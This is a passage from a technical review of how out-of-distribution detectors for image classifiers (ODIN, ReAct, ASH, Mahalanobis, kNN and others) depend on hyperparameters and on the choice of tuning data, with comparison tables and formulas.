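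Small errors in the perturbation seem to matter less. For the cropped Tiny ImageNet images, Liang and colleagues give a perturbation of 0.0012 in one place and 0.0014 in another. These are neighbouring values on their grid, and their FPR95 values are 4.2% and 4.3% respectively.

All of these collections are far from CIFAR-10. For a harder test, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as OOD. On the DenseNet, the best temperature for these near OOD images was 1, while the best value for the photograph collections was at the opposite end of the grid. Even with the best settings, FPR95 was 81.1%, compared with 84.1% for MSP.

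They also varied the size of the tuning set from 200 to 2,000 images and found that FPR95 stabilized above about 1,000 images. ODIN has only two settings to tune, so a detector with more settings may need more tuning images.

### Percentiles in ReAct and ASH

The sweeps of ReAct and ASH are easier to compare because both groups used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the same four OOD collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures. The percentiles are not comparable, because ReAct's is the share of activations left unchanged and ASH's is the share set to zero. The table shows the average FPR95 over the four collections, as reported by Sun, Guo and Li for ReAct and by Djurisic and colleagues for ASH. The energy score without shaping has an FPR95 of 58.41%.

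| Percentile | ReAct | ASH-S | ASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 74.62 | – | 22.73 |
| 70 | – | 31.64 | 22.39 |
| 80 | 41.51 | 26.59 | 24.04 |
| 85 | 34.08 | 24.28 | 25.26 |
| 90 | 31.43 | 22.80 | 27.58 |
| 95 | 35.39 | 25.97 | 32.64 |
| 99 | 44.57 | 40.49 | 45.43 |

ReAct's full sweep also included the 10th percentile, which gave the worst result, 74.70%. Setting the percentile too low does more harm than setting it too high. Even the 99th percentile beats the unclipped network by 14 points, whereas the 65th is 16 points worse than no clipping. The best percentile, the 90th, corresponds to a ceiling of 1.00 on this network and the 65th to 0.50, so halving the best ceiling is enough to cause this loss. A higher percentile is therefore the safer choice for a user who is unsure.

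Every tested setting of ASH-S and ASH-B between the 70th and 99th percentiles beats the plain energy score. Djurisic and colleagues describe performance between 60 and 90 as relatively steady, which fits the AUROC of ASH-S better than its FPR95. Lowering the percentile from 90 to 70 reduces AUROC by less than two points, from 95.12% to 93.33%, but raises FPR95 by almost nine.

One percentile controls both pruning and rescaling in ASH-S, so the flat part of its curve may result from two large effects that partly cancel. In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, ASH's results lie between those of pruning alone and rescaling alone. The best percentile could be different for a network in which one effect is stronger.

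Sun, Guo and Li chose their percentile by tuning on images of noise, and it was also the best of the seven on the real OOD images. This is good evidence that noise was an adequate substitute for real OOD images with this network. Djurisic and colleagues' main result for ASH-S, 22.80%, is the lowest value in a sweep of percentiles on the same four collections that they used to compare it with other detectors. ASH-S can therefore reach 22.80% with a well-chosen percentile, but a user who has to choose one without seeing the OOD inputs may do worse.

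### What a sweep around the best setting can show

Some flatness near the best setting is to be expected from any smooth curve. Let $F(s)$ be FPR95 as a function of a setting $s$, and let $s^*$ be a setting inside the range where $F$ is lowest. The slope there is zero, so for small changes

$$F(s)\approx F(s^*)+\tfrac12 F''(s^*)\,(s-s^*)^2$$

Halving the distance from the best setting cuts the loss in performance to about a quarter. ReAct follows this rule fairly well below its best percentile. Lowering the percentile from 90 to 85 raises FPR95 by 2.65 points. By the rule, lowering it to 80 should raise FPR95 by 10.6 points, and the measured increase is 10.1. A developer can therefore make almost any detector look stable by sweeping a narrow enough range. It is more informative to compare the width of the good range with the errors users are likely to make.

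A wide sweep shows how much a given error in the setting worsens detection on one network with one group of OOD collections, and whether it is safer to set the value too high or too low. It can also rule out that a result depends on one exact value. But users rarely start from the best setting for their own network, because finding it would require the OOD inputs that they will face later. They usually copy the published setting, and the sweep doesn't show whether that setting works well on another network.

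Djurisic and colleagues' results are mixed on whether a percentile chosen for one network works on another. They ran ASH-S on VGG-16, an older type of network, also trained on ImageNet. The 90th percentile, the best for ResNet-50, gave an FPR95 of 52.09%, barely better than the energy score's 54.33%. The 99th percentile, the worst in the ResNet-50 sweep, gave 41.49%. For ASH-B on a DenseNet-121, the published 65th percentile gave 47.08% and the 90th gave 30.38%, although the 65th had been better by about five points on ResNet-50. Using the published setting instead of the better one would have raised FPR95 by at least 10 points in the first case and 16 in the second, much more than the ResNet-50 sweep suggests for a moderate error. But ASH-S's published setting worked well on the DenseNet-121, with an FPR95 of 30.30%, compared with 50.40% for the energy score.

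ReAct's percentile setting has carried over better to other networks and data sets in its developers' own tests. Sun, Guo and Li kept it at 90 for a MobileNet trained on ImageNet and for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and FPR95 was lower than with the energy score alone in all three cases. The reduction ranged from less than 3 points on CIFAR-10 to 17 points on the MobileNet. But when Djurisic and colleagues ran ReAct on DenseNets, FPR95 was slightly higher than with the energy score, at 29.00% against 26.59% on CIFAR-10 and 69.94% against 68.29% on CIFAR-100. They also reported that they could not exactly reproduce earlier ReAct results on these data sets.

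The best number of neighbours for the kNN detector differed widely between data sets, but the numbers that Sun, Ming and colleagues chose vary less as a share of the stored vectors. They equal 0.1% of the vectors for CIFAR-10, 0.4% for CIFAR-100 and about 0.08% for ImageNet, whose training set has 1.28 million images. Someone with a new data set would therefore do better to copy the share than the number.

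Varying one setting at a time also misses how settings interact. ASH normally computes a separate cutoff for each input. When Djurisic and colleagues instead used a fixed cutoff from the training data, the best percentile for ASH-S moved from 90 to 99. At the 90th percentile, the change raised FPR95 from 22.80% to 54.74%.

Some choices never appear in a sweep because they look like part of the method. ASH-S multiplies the remaining activations by an exponential function of the ratio between the total activation before and after pruning. When Djurisic and colleagues used the ratio itself instead of the exponential, FPR95 rose from 22.80% to 36.72%, a larger increase than any in the sweep between 70 and 95. The choice of layer matters even more. Applied in the third of the network's four blocks, ASH-S had an AUROC of 41.39%, worse than chance, and the network classified only 5.21% of ID images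 correctly.

### A training method with three settings

In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a trained classifier to respond less to the backgrounds of its training images. They reason that OOD photographs often share backgrounds, such as branches or flowers, with ID photographs. The method has three settings, which take effect during training, unlike the percentiles above.

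The network divides an image into a grid of positions and computes a feature vector $z_j$ for each. If the probability of the image's labelled class at a position is below a threshold $\delta$, the method treats the position as background. It then adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z_j\in S}\max\left(\lVert z_j\rVert-\mu,\,0\right)$$

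Here $S$ is the set of background vectors, $\mu$ is the length above which the penalty applies to a vector, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. After fine-tuning, Ye and colleagues compute the energy score with ReAct's clipping.

They call the method stable for $\delta$ between 0.007 and 0.012, $\mu$ between 1.5 and 4.0 and $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1.5. They based these ranges on tests with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. Their main experiments on these data sets used 0.01 for $\delta$, 2 or 3 for $\mu$ and 1 for $\lambda$, so the ranges surround values they already knew to work.

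Their own settings for CIFAR-10, a $\delta$ of 0.1 and a $\mu$ of 1, lie outside two of the three ranges. The value of $\delta$ probably differs because it depends on the number of classes. In all three cases it equals one divided by that number, which is the probability a classifier would assign to each class if its prediction were uniform. For a 20-class problem, 0.05 would then be a better starting point than the published range. A sweep over multiples of this probability would have been more useful to other users than one over absolute values.

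By "stable", Ye and colleagues partly mean that each curve stays above the best earlier method that trains on ID data alone. On CIFAR-100, their method has an average AUROC of 92.31% and the earlier method has 88.31%, so a setting could lose almost four points and still do better. On ImageNet-100 the margin is only 1.1 points, which makes the same criterion much stricter.

Each point on these curves requires a new fine-tuning run, so part of the difference between two points can be due to chance. The method also relies on correct labels. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", the positions that show the dog will often have a low probability for "cat", and the penalty will treat the dog as background. The sweep cannot reveal this problem because it varies only the settings.

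### Tuning the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images

Lee and colleagues claimed that the Mahalanobis detector is robust to the choice of hyperparameters, to random labels and to small training sets. They trained a DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested each trained network on three OOD datasets, for a total of 18 combinations.

In the standard version of the test, the tuning set for each combination contained 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from that combination's OOD collection. Lee and colleagues used this set to choose a perturbation size from eleven values between 0 and 0.2 and to fit the layer weights. For ODIN, they chose one of the same eleven perturbation sizes and one of four temperatures.

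To test robustness to hyperparameters, they replaced the OOD images used for tuning with adversarial ones. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) creates an adversarial image from an ID image by shifting every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The tuning then needs no OOD data and chooses the layer weights and perturbation size that best separate ID images from adversarial ones, in the hope that these settings also separate ID images from OOD images.

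Lee and colleagues state that the detector maintains its performance under this substitution. Their table supports this in 12 of the 18 combinations, where TNR (the share of OOD images that the detector rejects at the usual threshold) changes by less than two points. TNR falls by 4.3 points in another combination and by 20 points or more in the remaining five. The table below lists these five and, in the first row, one of the stable cases.

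| Network and ID data | OOD data | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial | ODIN, tuned on OOD | ODIN, tuned on adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8 | 89.6 | 86.2 | 70.5 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.5 | 62.2 | 70.6 | 39.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4 | 75.8 | 86.6 | 40.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 12.2 |
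| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.9 | 70.3 | 49.2 | 33.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 | 56.6 | 45.6 | 31.6 |

In the worst case, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with SVHN as the OOD set, AUROC falls from 98.4% to 84.4%. The substitution changes only the layer weights and the perturbation size, not the network or the test images, so tuning alone accounts for the loss. MSP, which needs no tuning, has a TNR of 20.3% in both versions.

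The typical loss in TNR is small but the worst is very large, so an average is a poor summary. Over all 18 combinations, the median loss is less than one point and the mean is 8.5. A user with a new classifier cannot know in advance whether the loss will be small or large, because measuring it requires OOD images from the right source.

The Mahalanobis detector still scores higher than ODIN in every combination, but it sometimes loses more points. ODIN's mean loss is 11.1 points, not much more than the Mahalanobis detector's 8.5. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and LSUN as the OOD set, the Mahalanobis detector loses 34.3 points and ODIN only 14.0, which leaves their AUROC values almost equal, at 82.3% and 81.9%.

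Lee and colleagues also say that their detector, tuned on adversarial images, outperforms ODIN tuned on real OOD images. Measured by TNR, this holds in 15 of the 18 combinations. SVHN is the OOD set in all three exceptions.

A plausible explanation for the large losses is that adversarial images stand out in different layers than house numbers do, so the logistic regression puts its weight on the wrong layers. Lee and colleagues tested each addition to the plain formula separately, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set. Adding only the perturbation raises TNR from 54.5% to 92.3%, and adding only the other layers raises it to 91.5%. The full detector reaches 75.8% when tuned on adversarial images, so it keeps about half of its improvement over the plain formula.

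The result is similar when the inputs to be detected are themselves adversarial. Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on FGSM images and tested it on images from three other attacks. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC for the Carlini–Wagner attack was 93.9%, only slightly lower than the 95.8% they got by tuning on that attack itself. For DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, it was 78.1% instead of 91.6%. On the ResNet trained on SVHN, AUROC for DeepFool was 72.2% instead of 95.7%, which is below the 84.3% of an older detector based on feature density and softmax confidence.

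Results from the developers of rival detectors suggest that the plain formula can fail completely. Ye and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector, also with a 34-layer ResNet. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD set, their AUROC was 94.1%, close to the 93.9% that Lee and colleagues measured for the plain formula, so they may have run it without the additions. With CIFAR-100, their AUROC on SVHN was 54.6%, close to chance, and the detector rejected only about 1% of the OOD images, whereas Lee and colleagues reported that their tuned version rejected 91.9%. The lower figure may be too pessimistic, because developers have little incentive to tune a competitor's detector well, and the higher one may be too optimistic for a user without OOD data. Still, a gap of 90 points between two published results for the same detector, data sets and type of network is hard to reconcile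 with robustness to the choice of settings. Independent experiments on tuning data can separate the effect of tuning from the effect of differences in implementation.

### Random labels and small training sets

To test their other two claims, Lee and colleagues trained the 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, first with fewer and fewer training images and then, in a separate series of tests, with random labels on an increasing percentage of the images. They compared the AUROC of MSP, ODIN and their own Mahalanobis detector, and concluded that only the Mahalanobis detector keeps a high AUROC when training images are few or labels are noisy.

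An important strength of the design is that the class means, the covariance and the network all come from the same altered training data, as they would in practice. A test that kept the network fixed and altered only the fitting set would miss the damage to the features. But because all three change at once, the charts can't show why one detector degrades less than another. Part of MSP's decline, for example, may reflect the classifier's lower accuracy.

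Tuning could also explain part of the result. In their general set-up, Lee and colleagues use 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images for tuning, and they do not mention a different procedure for these two tests. If they retuned the detector for each altered training set, the logistic regression could compensate for much of the damage. For example, wrong labels might pull the class means in the last layer so close together that this layer's score is nearly useless. The regression would then give the layer a weight near zero and rely on earlier layers, where house numbers may still differ from animals in their edges and colours. Lee and colleagues point out that the fitted weights protect the detector against layers with poor scores.

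Neither of the other detectors has this protection. The charts would then show that a detector with several layers and a clean tuning set withstands noisy labels. That finding is useful, but narrower than showing that the distance score is robust. Someone with few labelled images may well also lack 1,000 OOD images. Repeating the test with the last layer alone, or with weights from a network trained on clean labels, would show how much the tuning contributes.

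The results may also vary by chance, because each bar requires a newly trained network. Lee and colleagues report averaging five runs of their experiments on adding new classes to a classifier, but they mention no repetition for the tests with random labels and small training sets. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a large, consistent gap between detectors over a whole series, but it could explain small differences between neighbouring bars.

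The term "random label" is also ambiguous. If the new label can be any of the ten classes, one in ten relabelled images keeps its correct label. With 40% random labels, 36% of all labels are then wrong on average, and if the features are fixed, each class mean keeps 0.60 of its distance from the overall mean. If the draw excludes the correct class, 40% of all labels are wrong and each class mean keeps 0.56 of that distance. The difference is modest, but it matters when comparing these results with experiments that report the rate of wrong labels.

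Either way, the noise is uniform, and only later experiments tested detectors with the mistakes of human annotators.

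## Experiments that change the tuning data

Developers usually choose a detector's hyperparameters on OOD examples, but users rarely know what kind of OOD input they will meet. A hospital may tune the detector for its skin-lesion classifier on photographs with ink marks and then receive blurred ones, so the detector runs with settings chosen for a different problem. Lee and colleagues' tests with adversarial images suggest that such a mismatch can make the Mahalanobis detector perform much worse, and other researchers have run experiments that mainly vary the tuning set.

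### How OpenOOD fixes the tuning set

OpenOOD is a public benchmark and code base that runs many detectors under one protocol, with the tuning data specified in advance. As Mondal and colleagues describe, it tunes all detectors for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on validation images from Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet classifiers, it uses validation images from OpenImage-O, a collection of varied photographs. Each detector then keeps the same settings for every OOD collection in the test. This is stricter than the original ODIN procedure, which searched for settings separately for each collection.

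Both tuning collections also appear in the test, so the OOD inputs there are still not entirely unknown. Tiny ImageNet is one of the two near OOD sets for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O is one of the three far OOD sets for ImageNet. The protocol therefore tunes detectors on near OOD inputs for CIFAR and on far OOD inputs for ImageNet. If a detector needs different settings for the two kinds, its averages will partly reflect which kind was used for tuning.

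### Tuning on one OOD set and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tested detectors on OOD collections that were not used for tuning. Each trial used one collection for the ID images, a second for the OOD images used to choose the settings and threshold, and a third for the OOD test images. They drew on seven image collections and two kinds of random noise, and ran each method on all 308 compatible combinations. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing would score 50%.

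Their clearest result came from an ordinary binary classifier trained to distinguish the ID images from the tuning OOD images. It was almost perfect on new images from the same two collections, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the OOD images came from the third collection, because it had learned what was peculiar to the OOD collection used for tuning. Methods with more freedom to fit the tuning set generally lost more accuracy when the OOD collection changed.

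ODIN, which has only two settings and a threshold, did better. It was the most accurate method on the larger images, but its average accuracy on them was still below 80%. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was ready for use on such images. They did not test the Mahalanobis detector.

Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as on the order of the scores, so these losses do not all come from badly chosen hyperparameters. Suppose all ID images score above 10, the tuning OOD images score below 2 and the test OOD images score between 6 and 8. Any threshold between 2 and 10 is perfect on the tuning set, but a threshold of 4 accepts every OOD test image, giving 50% accuracy even though AUROC is 100%. MSP can lose accuracy in this experiment for the same reason, although the threshold is the only thing it tunes.

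In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani repeated the experiment with AUROC, which doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. They trained five DenseNets and five Wide ResNets on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on one OOD data set at a time and tested them on the others.

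The best tuning set for the Mahalanobis detector depended on which OOD images it was tested on. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it detected resized Tiny ImageNet images best after tuning on scene photographs from iSUN or LSUN, or on Gaussian noise. It detected Fashion-MNIST images (small grey pictures of clothes) best after tuning on MNIST (handwritten digits) or notMNIST (printed letters).

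Techapanurak and colleagues also give averages over the tuning sets. Each row of their detailed table almost certainly stands for one test set, although they describe the rows as tuning sets when introducing the table. The rows' MSP values match those they report elsewhere for the test set of the same name. On that reading, the table below compares tuning on the test collection itself with tuning on the other collections, for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The values are AUROC in percent.

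| Network | OOD test images | MSP | ODIN, tuned on same | ODIN, tuned on others | Mahalanobis, tuned on same | Mahalanobis, tuned on others | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 77.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 96.8 | 75.3 | 97.8 |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 77.4 | 91.6 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 68.9 | 96.9 |
| DenseNet | Food-101 (dishes) | 84.4 | 90.8 | 83.9 | 67.1 | 62.7 | 90.8 |
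| Wide ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 76.7 | 86.3 | 84.6 | 97.8 | 88.3 | 95.8 |
| Wide ResNet | SVHN | 79.8 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 98.0 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Wide ResNet | Food-101 (dishes) | 89.3 | 90.8 | 83.8 | 91.2 | 80.5 | 92.5 |

When tuned on other collections, ODIN loses between 2 and 11 points and the Mahalanobis detector loses between 4 and 28. On the DenseNets, the Mahalanobis detector then does worse than MSP, which needs no tuning, in all three rows. It also does worse than ODIN there, although Lee and colleagues found it ahead of ODIN in all of their own comparisons, including those with adversarial tuning.

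At least one of the tuning sets behind these averages made a detector worse than chance. For the DenseNets with SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector has a mean of 68.9% and a standard deviation of 29.7 points. Because AUROC can't exceed 100%, values with this mean can spread so widely only if at least one of them is below 45%, and chance is 50%. The tuning sets include pure noise and handwritten digits, which a careful user might not have picked for a classifier of colour photographs, so the averages may be too pessimistic for such a user.

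In the same experiment, Techapanurak and colleagues noticed that the cropped Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images distributed with ODIN's code, which are widely used as OOD data, have a black frame two pixels wide. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN's AUROC on the cropped Tiny ImageNet images was 94.5% with the frame and 88.5% without it, even though they tuned ODIN on the matching version each time. A detector tuned on framed images may partly learn to recognise the frame, which images in real use are unlikely to have.

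### A score with nothing to tune

The last column of the table shows Techapanurak and colleagues' own proposal, which avoids the choice of a tuning set. It compares the direction of the feature vector $h(x)$ with the direction of each class's weight vector $w_i$ in the last layer:

$$\cos\theta_i=\frac{w_i^\top h(x)}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert},\qquad \text{score}(x)=\max_i\cos\theta_i$$

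The network has to be trained with these cosines in place of the usual logits, so the method is not post-hoc. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for the softmax. With 100 classes, the highest possible probability would be $e/(e+99e^{-1})$, or about 7%. The network therefore multiplies all cosines by a scale $s$ before the softmax.

A fixed scale would be another hyperparameter, and detection performance is sensitive to it. With resized Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set, a scale of 32 gave an AUROC of 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and 89.0% on CIFAR-100, while a scale of 128 gave 62.0% and 94.8%. Techapanurak and colleagues instead have the network compute the scale from each input's features, using weights learned with the rest of the network. The detection score uses only the cosine.

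The method still has design choices, such as excluding the last layer from weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and Tiny ImageNet, one of the test collections, as the OOD data, this exclusion raised AUROC from 91.3% to 95.8%. The design is therefore not wholly independent of OOD data, but Techapanurak and colleagues kept it the same for both ID data sets and all OOD collections, so users have nothing left to choose. The method also lowers classification accuracy, from 81.0% to 78.5% for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. The researchers suggest keeping the standard network for classification and using the cosine network only for detection, which means training and running two networks.

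### Holding out training classes

Most users want to keep the network they have already trained. For them, a February 2026 preprint by Mondal and colleagues looks for a way to tune post-hoc detectors without OOD images. To show the problem with the usual choice of tuning images, they tuned several leading detectors on different collections from OpenOOD and plotted the mean and standard deviation of FPR95 across the tuning sets. For some test collections, FPR95 varied enough to change the ranking of the detectors.

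Their solution is to treat some of the training classes as OOD. The idea has a precedent. As Techapanurak and colleagues describe, Vyas and colleagues (2018) had trained an ensemble in which each network treats a different group of classes as OOD, but they still chose their hyperparameters on real OOD images from iSUN. Mondal and colleagues use held-out classes for the tuning itself, in these steps:

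1. Pick $M$ of the training classes at random and set them aside as simulated OOD classes.
2. Train a new network of the same type on the remaining classes.
3. Draw $S$ tuning sets, each with equal numbers of images from the known and the held-out classes.
4. Repeat these steps with other random choices of $M$ classes, which gives $N$ networks in total.
5. Search for the detector settings $\phi$ with the highest average AUROC over all networks and tuning sets.
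6. Do all of this for several values of $M$, draw fresh images for each, and keep the value of $M$ with the highest average AUROC on them.
7. Use the settings found for this $M$ with the original network, which knows all the classes.

The average in the fifth step is

$$\bar A(\phi\mid M)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\text{AUROC}\big(\phi;\,f_i,\,D^{\text{ID}}_{i,j},\,D^{\text{OOD}}_{i,j}\big)$$

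where $f_i$ is the $i$-th network and the two $D$ terms are the known and the held-out images in its $j$-th tuning set. With CIFAR-10 and $M=2$, for instance, a network might learn every class except dogs and ships. The search then favours settings that give dogs and ships low scores and the other eight classes high ones. Averaging over many random choices keeps the result from depending on dogs and ships in particular.

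For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues held out one to five classes, with ten random choices for each number, so they had to train 50 extra networks. For CIFAR-100, they held out 5 to 40 classes and trained 80 extra networks. For ImageNet, they held out 50 to 300 classes and trained 30 extra networks for each type of network. The method is practical for classifiers of this size, but Mondal and colleagues warn that it would take a lot of computation for large language models and for networks that label every pixel.

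The held-out images come from the same source as the training images, so they are near OOD. Mondal and colleagues expect a detector tuned on these hard cases to recognise easier ones too. It may not, because far OOD inputs could produce activations that no held-out class produces, and tuning on held-out classes does not show how to treat them.

The rule for choosing $M$ may also favour easy detection problems, because each value of $M$ creates a different problem and the rule keeps the value with the highest AUROC. The results for ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, are consistent with this. For ASH, the rule chose 10 held-out classes, which gave an average AUROC of 88.4% on the real OOD collections, while 30 would have given 89.3%. The kNN detector also lost about 0.9 points because of the rule's choice. These losses are small, so the method does not depend much on finding the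 best $M$.

### Comparison with noise and adversarial images

Mondal and colleagues compared held-out classes with Gaussian noise images and adversarial images, the two substitutes that earlier developers had used. They tried three strengths of each and chose among them by the same rule as for $M$. They generated the adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method, as Lee and colleagues had.

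They tuned five detectors in these three ways. ReAct, the ASH-B variant of ASH and kNN each have one setting in this comparison. Variational rectified activation (VRA) has three settings. It sets low activations to zero, adds a constant to medium ones and clips high ones. PLF reshapes the activations with a piecewise linear function that has seven settings.

The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged here over the six OOD collections for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and over the five for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

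| Detector | Settings | CIFAR-100: noise | CIFAR-100: adversarial | CIFAR-100: held-out classes | ImageNet: noise | ImageNet: adversarial | ImageNet: held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| ASH-B | 1 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| kNN | 1 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 71.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
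| PLF | 7 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

A detector's score can stay stable while its rank changes, and vice versa. On CIFAR-100, ASH-B has almost the same average AUROC under all three ways of tuning, but it drops from second place when tuned with noise to last place when tuned with held-out classes, because the other detectors improve. On ImageNet, the five detectors rank in the same order under all three ways of tuning, although the AUROC of kNN changes by 11 points.

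Scores on individual OOD sets can change a lot even when the average is stable. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and MNIST as the OOD set, ASH-B scored 83.1% after adversarial tuning and 73.8% after tuning on held-out classes. On SVHN, it scored 80.0% after adversarial tuning and 84.4% after tuning on held-out classes.

With CIFAR-100, tuning on noise lowered performance most for the detectors with more settings. PLF's AUROC on MNIST was 51.8% after tuning on noise, hardly better than chance, and 78.7% after tuning on held-out classes. Its seven settings give the search many ways to separate noise from photographs, and most of them may not work for other OOD images. This agrees with what Shafaei and colleagues found for methods with more freedom to fit the tuning set.

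But the number of settings a detector has does not always predict how much the choice of tuning method affects its performance. kNN looked robust on CIFAR-10, where the choice among the three tuning methods changed its AUROC by less than 0.1 points on every OOD collection. On ImageNet with iNaturalist as the OOD set, however, it scored 63.8% after tuning on noise, 86.4% after adversarial tuning and 86.0% after tuning with held-out classes.

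A plausible explanation is that the noise was too easy to detect. If kNN separates noise from photographs almost perfectly whatever the number of neighbours, the search chooses that number almost arbitrarily. With the chosen value, the detector still reached 95.3% on Textures, whose surface patterns are perhaps closer to noise. Mondal and colleagues do not list the numbers of neighbours chosen. Their search went no higher than 500, although Sun, Ming and colleagues had settled on 1,000 for ImageNet.

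Even so, a better tuning set can't fix a detector that works badly with a given network. On a MobileNet, also trained on ImageNet, kNN's AUROC on iNaturalist was between 62% and 64% for all three ways of tuning.

On the ResNet-50, tuning on noise gave ReAct its best results on four of the five OOD collections, which supports Sun, Guo and Li's decision to tune it that way on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, ReAct did about 4 points worse on average when tuned on noise than when tuned on held-out classes, and 11 points worse on MNIST. A tuning method that works for one detector on one data set should therefore be tested again before it is used on another.

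Held-out classes gave the most consistent results across the five detectors, but not always the best ones. On the CIFAR data sets, they did best in 10 of 12 comparisons for each of VRA and PLF. For ASH-B on ImageNet-200, adversarial images did best in all five comparisons, and on the MobileNet, noise did best.

For PLF on ImageNet with the ResNet-50, Mondal and colleagues write that held-out classes won on all five OOD collections, but their table shows wins on only three. Noise did better on the other two, by a negligible 0.1 points on OpenImage-O and by 5.1 points on Textures. Held-out classes led by 9.3 points on SSB-hard, one of the two near OOD sets. Counting wins ignores the size of these differences. The ImageNet results also include no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point should not count for either side.

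### The remaining cost compared with real OOD images

The stronger test of held-out classes is to compare them with OpenOOD's own tuning, which uses real OOD images. This table shows Mondal and colleagues' results for ImageNet with the ResNet-50, again as AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Near OOD: OpenOOD tuning | Near OOD: held-out classes | Far OOD: OpenOOD tuning | Far OOD: held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
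| ReAct | 77.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| ASH-B | 78.2 | 78.2 | 95.7 | 95.3 |
| kNN | 71.1 | 71.5 | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| VRA | 77.8 | 75.3 | 94.9 | 91.9 |
| PLF | 76.8 | 78.1 | 95.3 | 91.9 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that their method works "without an appreciable performance loss". This is fair for the three detectors with one setting, which lose at most about one point of AUROC on far OOD inputs and nothing on near ones. VRA and PLF lose 3.0 and 3.4 points on far OOD inputs, which raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 5% to about 8%.

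Tuning on held-out classes improves PLF on near OOD inputs and worsens it on far ones. This is what one would expect from tuning on near OOD images, since OpenOOD tunes on OpenImage-O, a far set that also counts towards the far average. The same explanation does not fit VRA, which gets worse on near OOD inputs too, by 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, where OpenOOD tunes on a near set, PLF lost 3.0 points on near OOD inputs and 2.0 on far ones.

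OpenOOD's tuning images share a source with some of the test images, which gives its tuning an advantage in this comparison that no user would have. Part of the 3 points may therefore be due to knowing where the OOD inputs will come from. A fairer comparison would drop that source from the test, but readers cannot make this correction from the tables because Mondal and colleagues report OpenOOD's results only as averages over near and far collections.

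### Picking the best setting on the test data

Some researchers use no tuning set and report the setting that did best on the test images. This can matter a lot, for example when choosing which layer a Mahalanobis detector uses. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions and tested whether detectors flag photographs with ink marks, which were absent from the training images. Their main finding is that most detectors detect the marks better when the ink is similar in colour to the lesions. The Mahalanobis detector, for instance, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black.

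Anthony and colleagues then applied the plain Mahalanobis score at each of 66 places inside a ResNet-18 and averaged the results over 25 training runs. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink at most layers, but at some the advantage disappeared, so testing only one of those layers would have missed the effect. They also cite earlier work in which the best layer for one kind of artefact was the worst for another.

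They sensibly conclude that a study should cover many settings. But for their main results, they chose the setting with the highest mean AUROC separately for each type of artefact, using the same images on which they measured performance, so the reported AUROC overestimates what a user would get.

The user has to choose a single setting before knowing the OOD inputs. Suppose one layer has an AUROC of 90% for ink marks and 60% for colour charts, and another has 70% and 80%. Picking the better layer for each artefact gives an average of 85%, but a detector with one fixed layer can't achieve this, because either layer on its own averages 75%.

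The other reason is chance. A measured AUROC differs somewhat from its true value because the test contains a limited number of images. The setting with the highest measured value is likely to be one whose error happened to be positive. If $m$ settings all have the same true AUROC $A$ and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the best result is

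$$E\big[\max_j \hat A_j\big]=A+c_m\,\sigma$$
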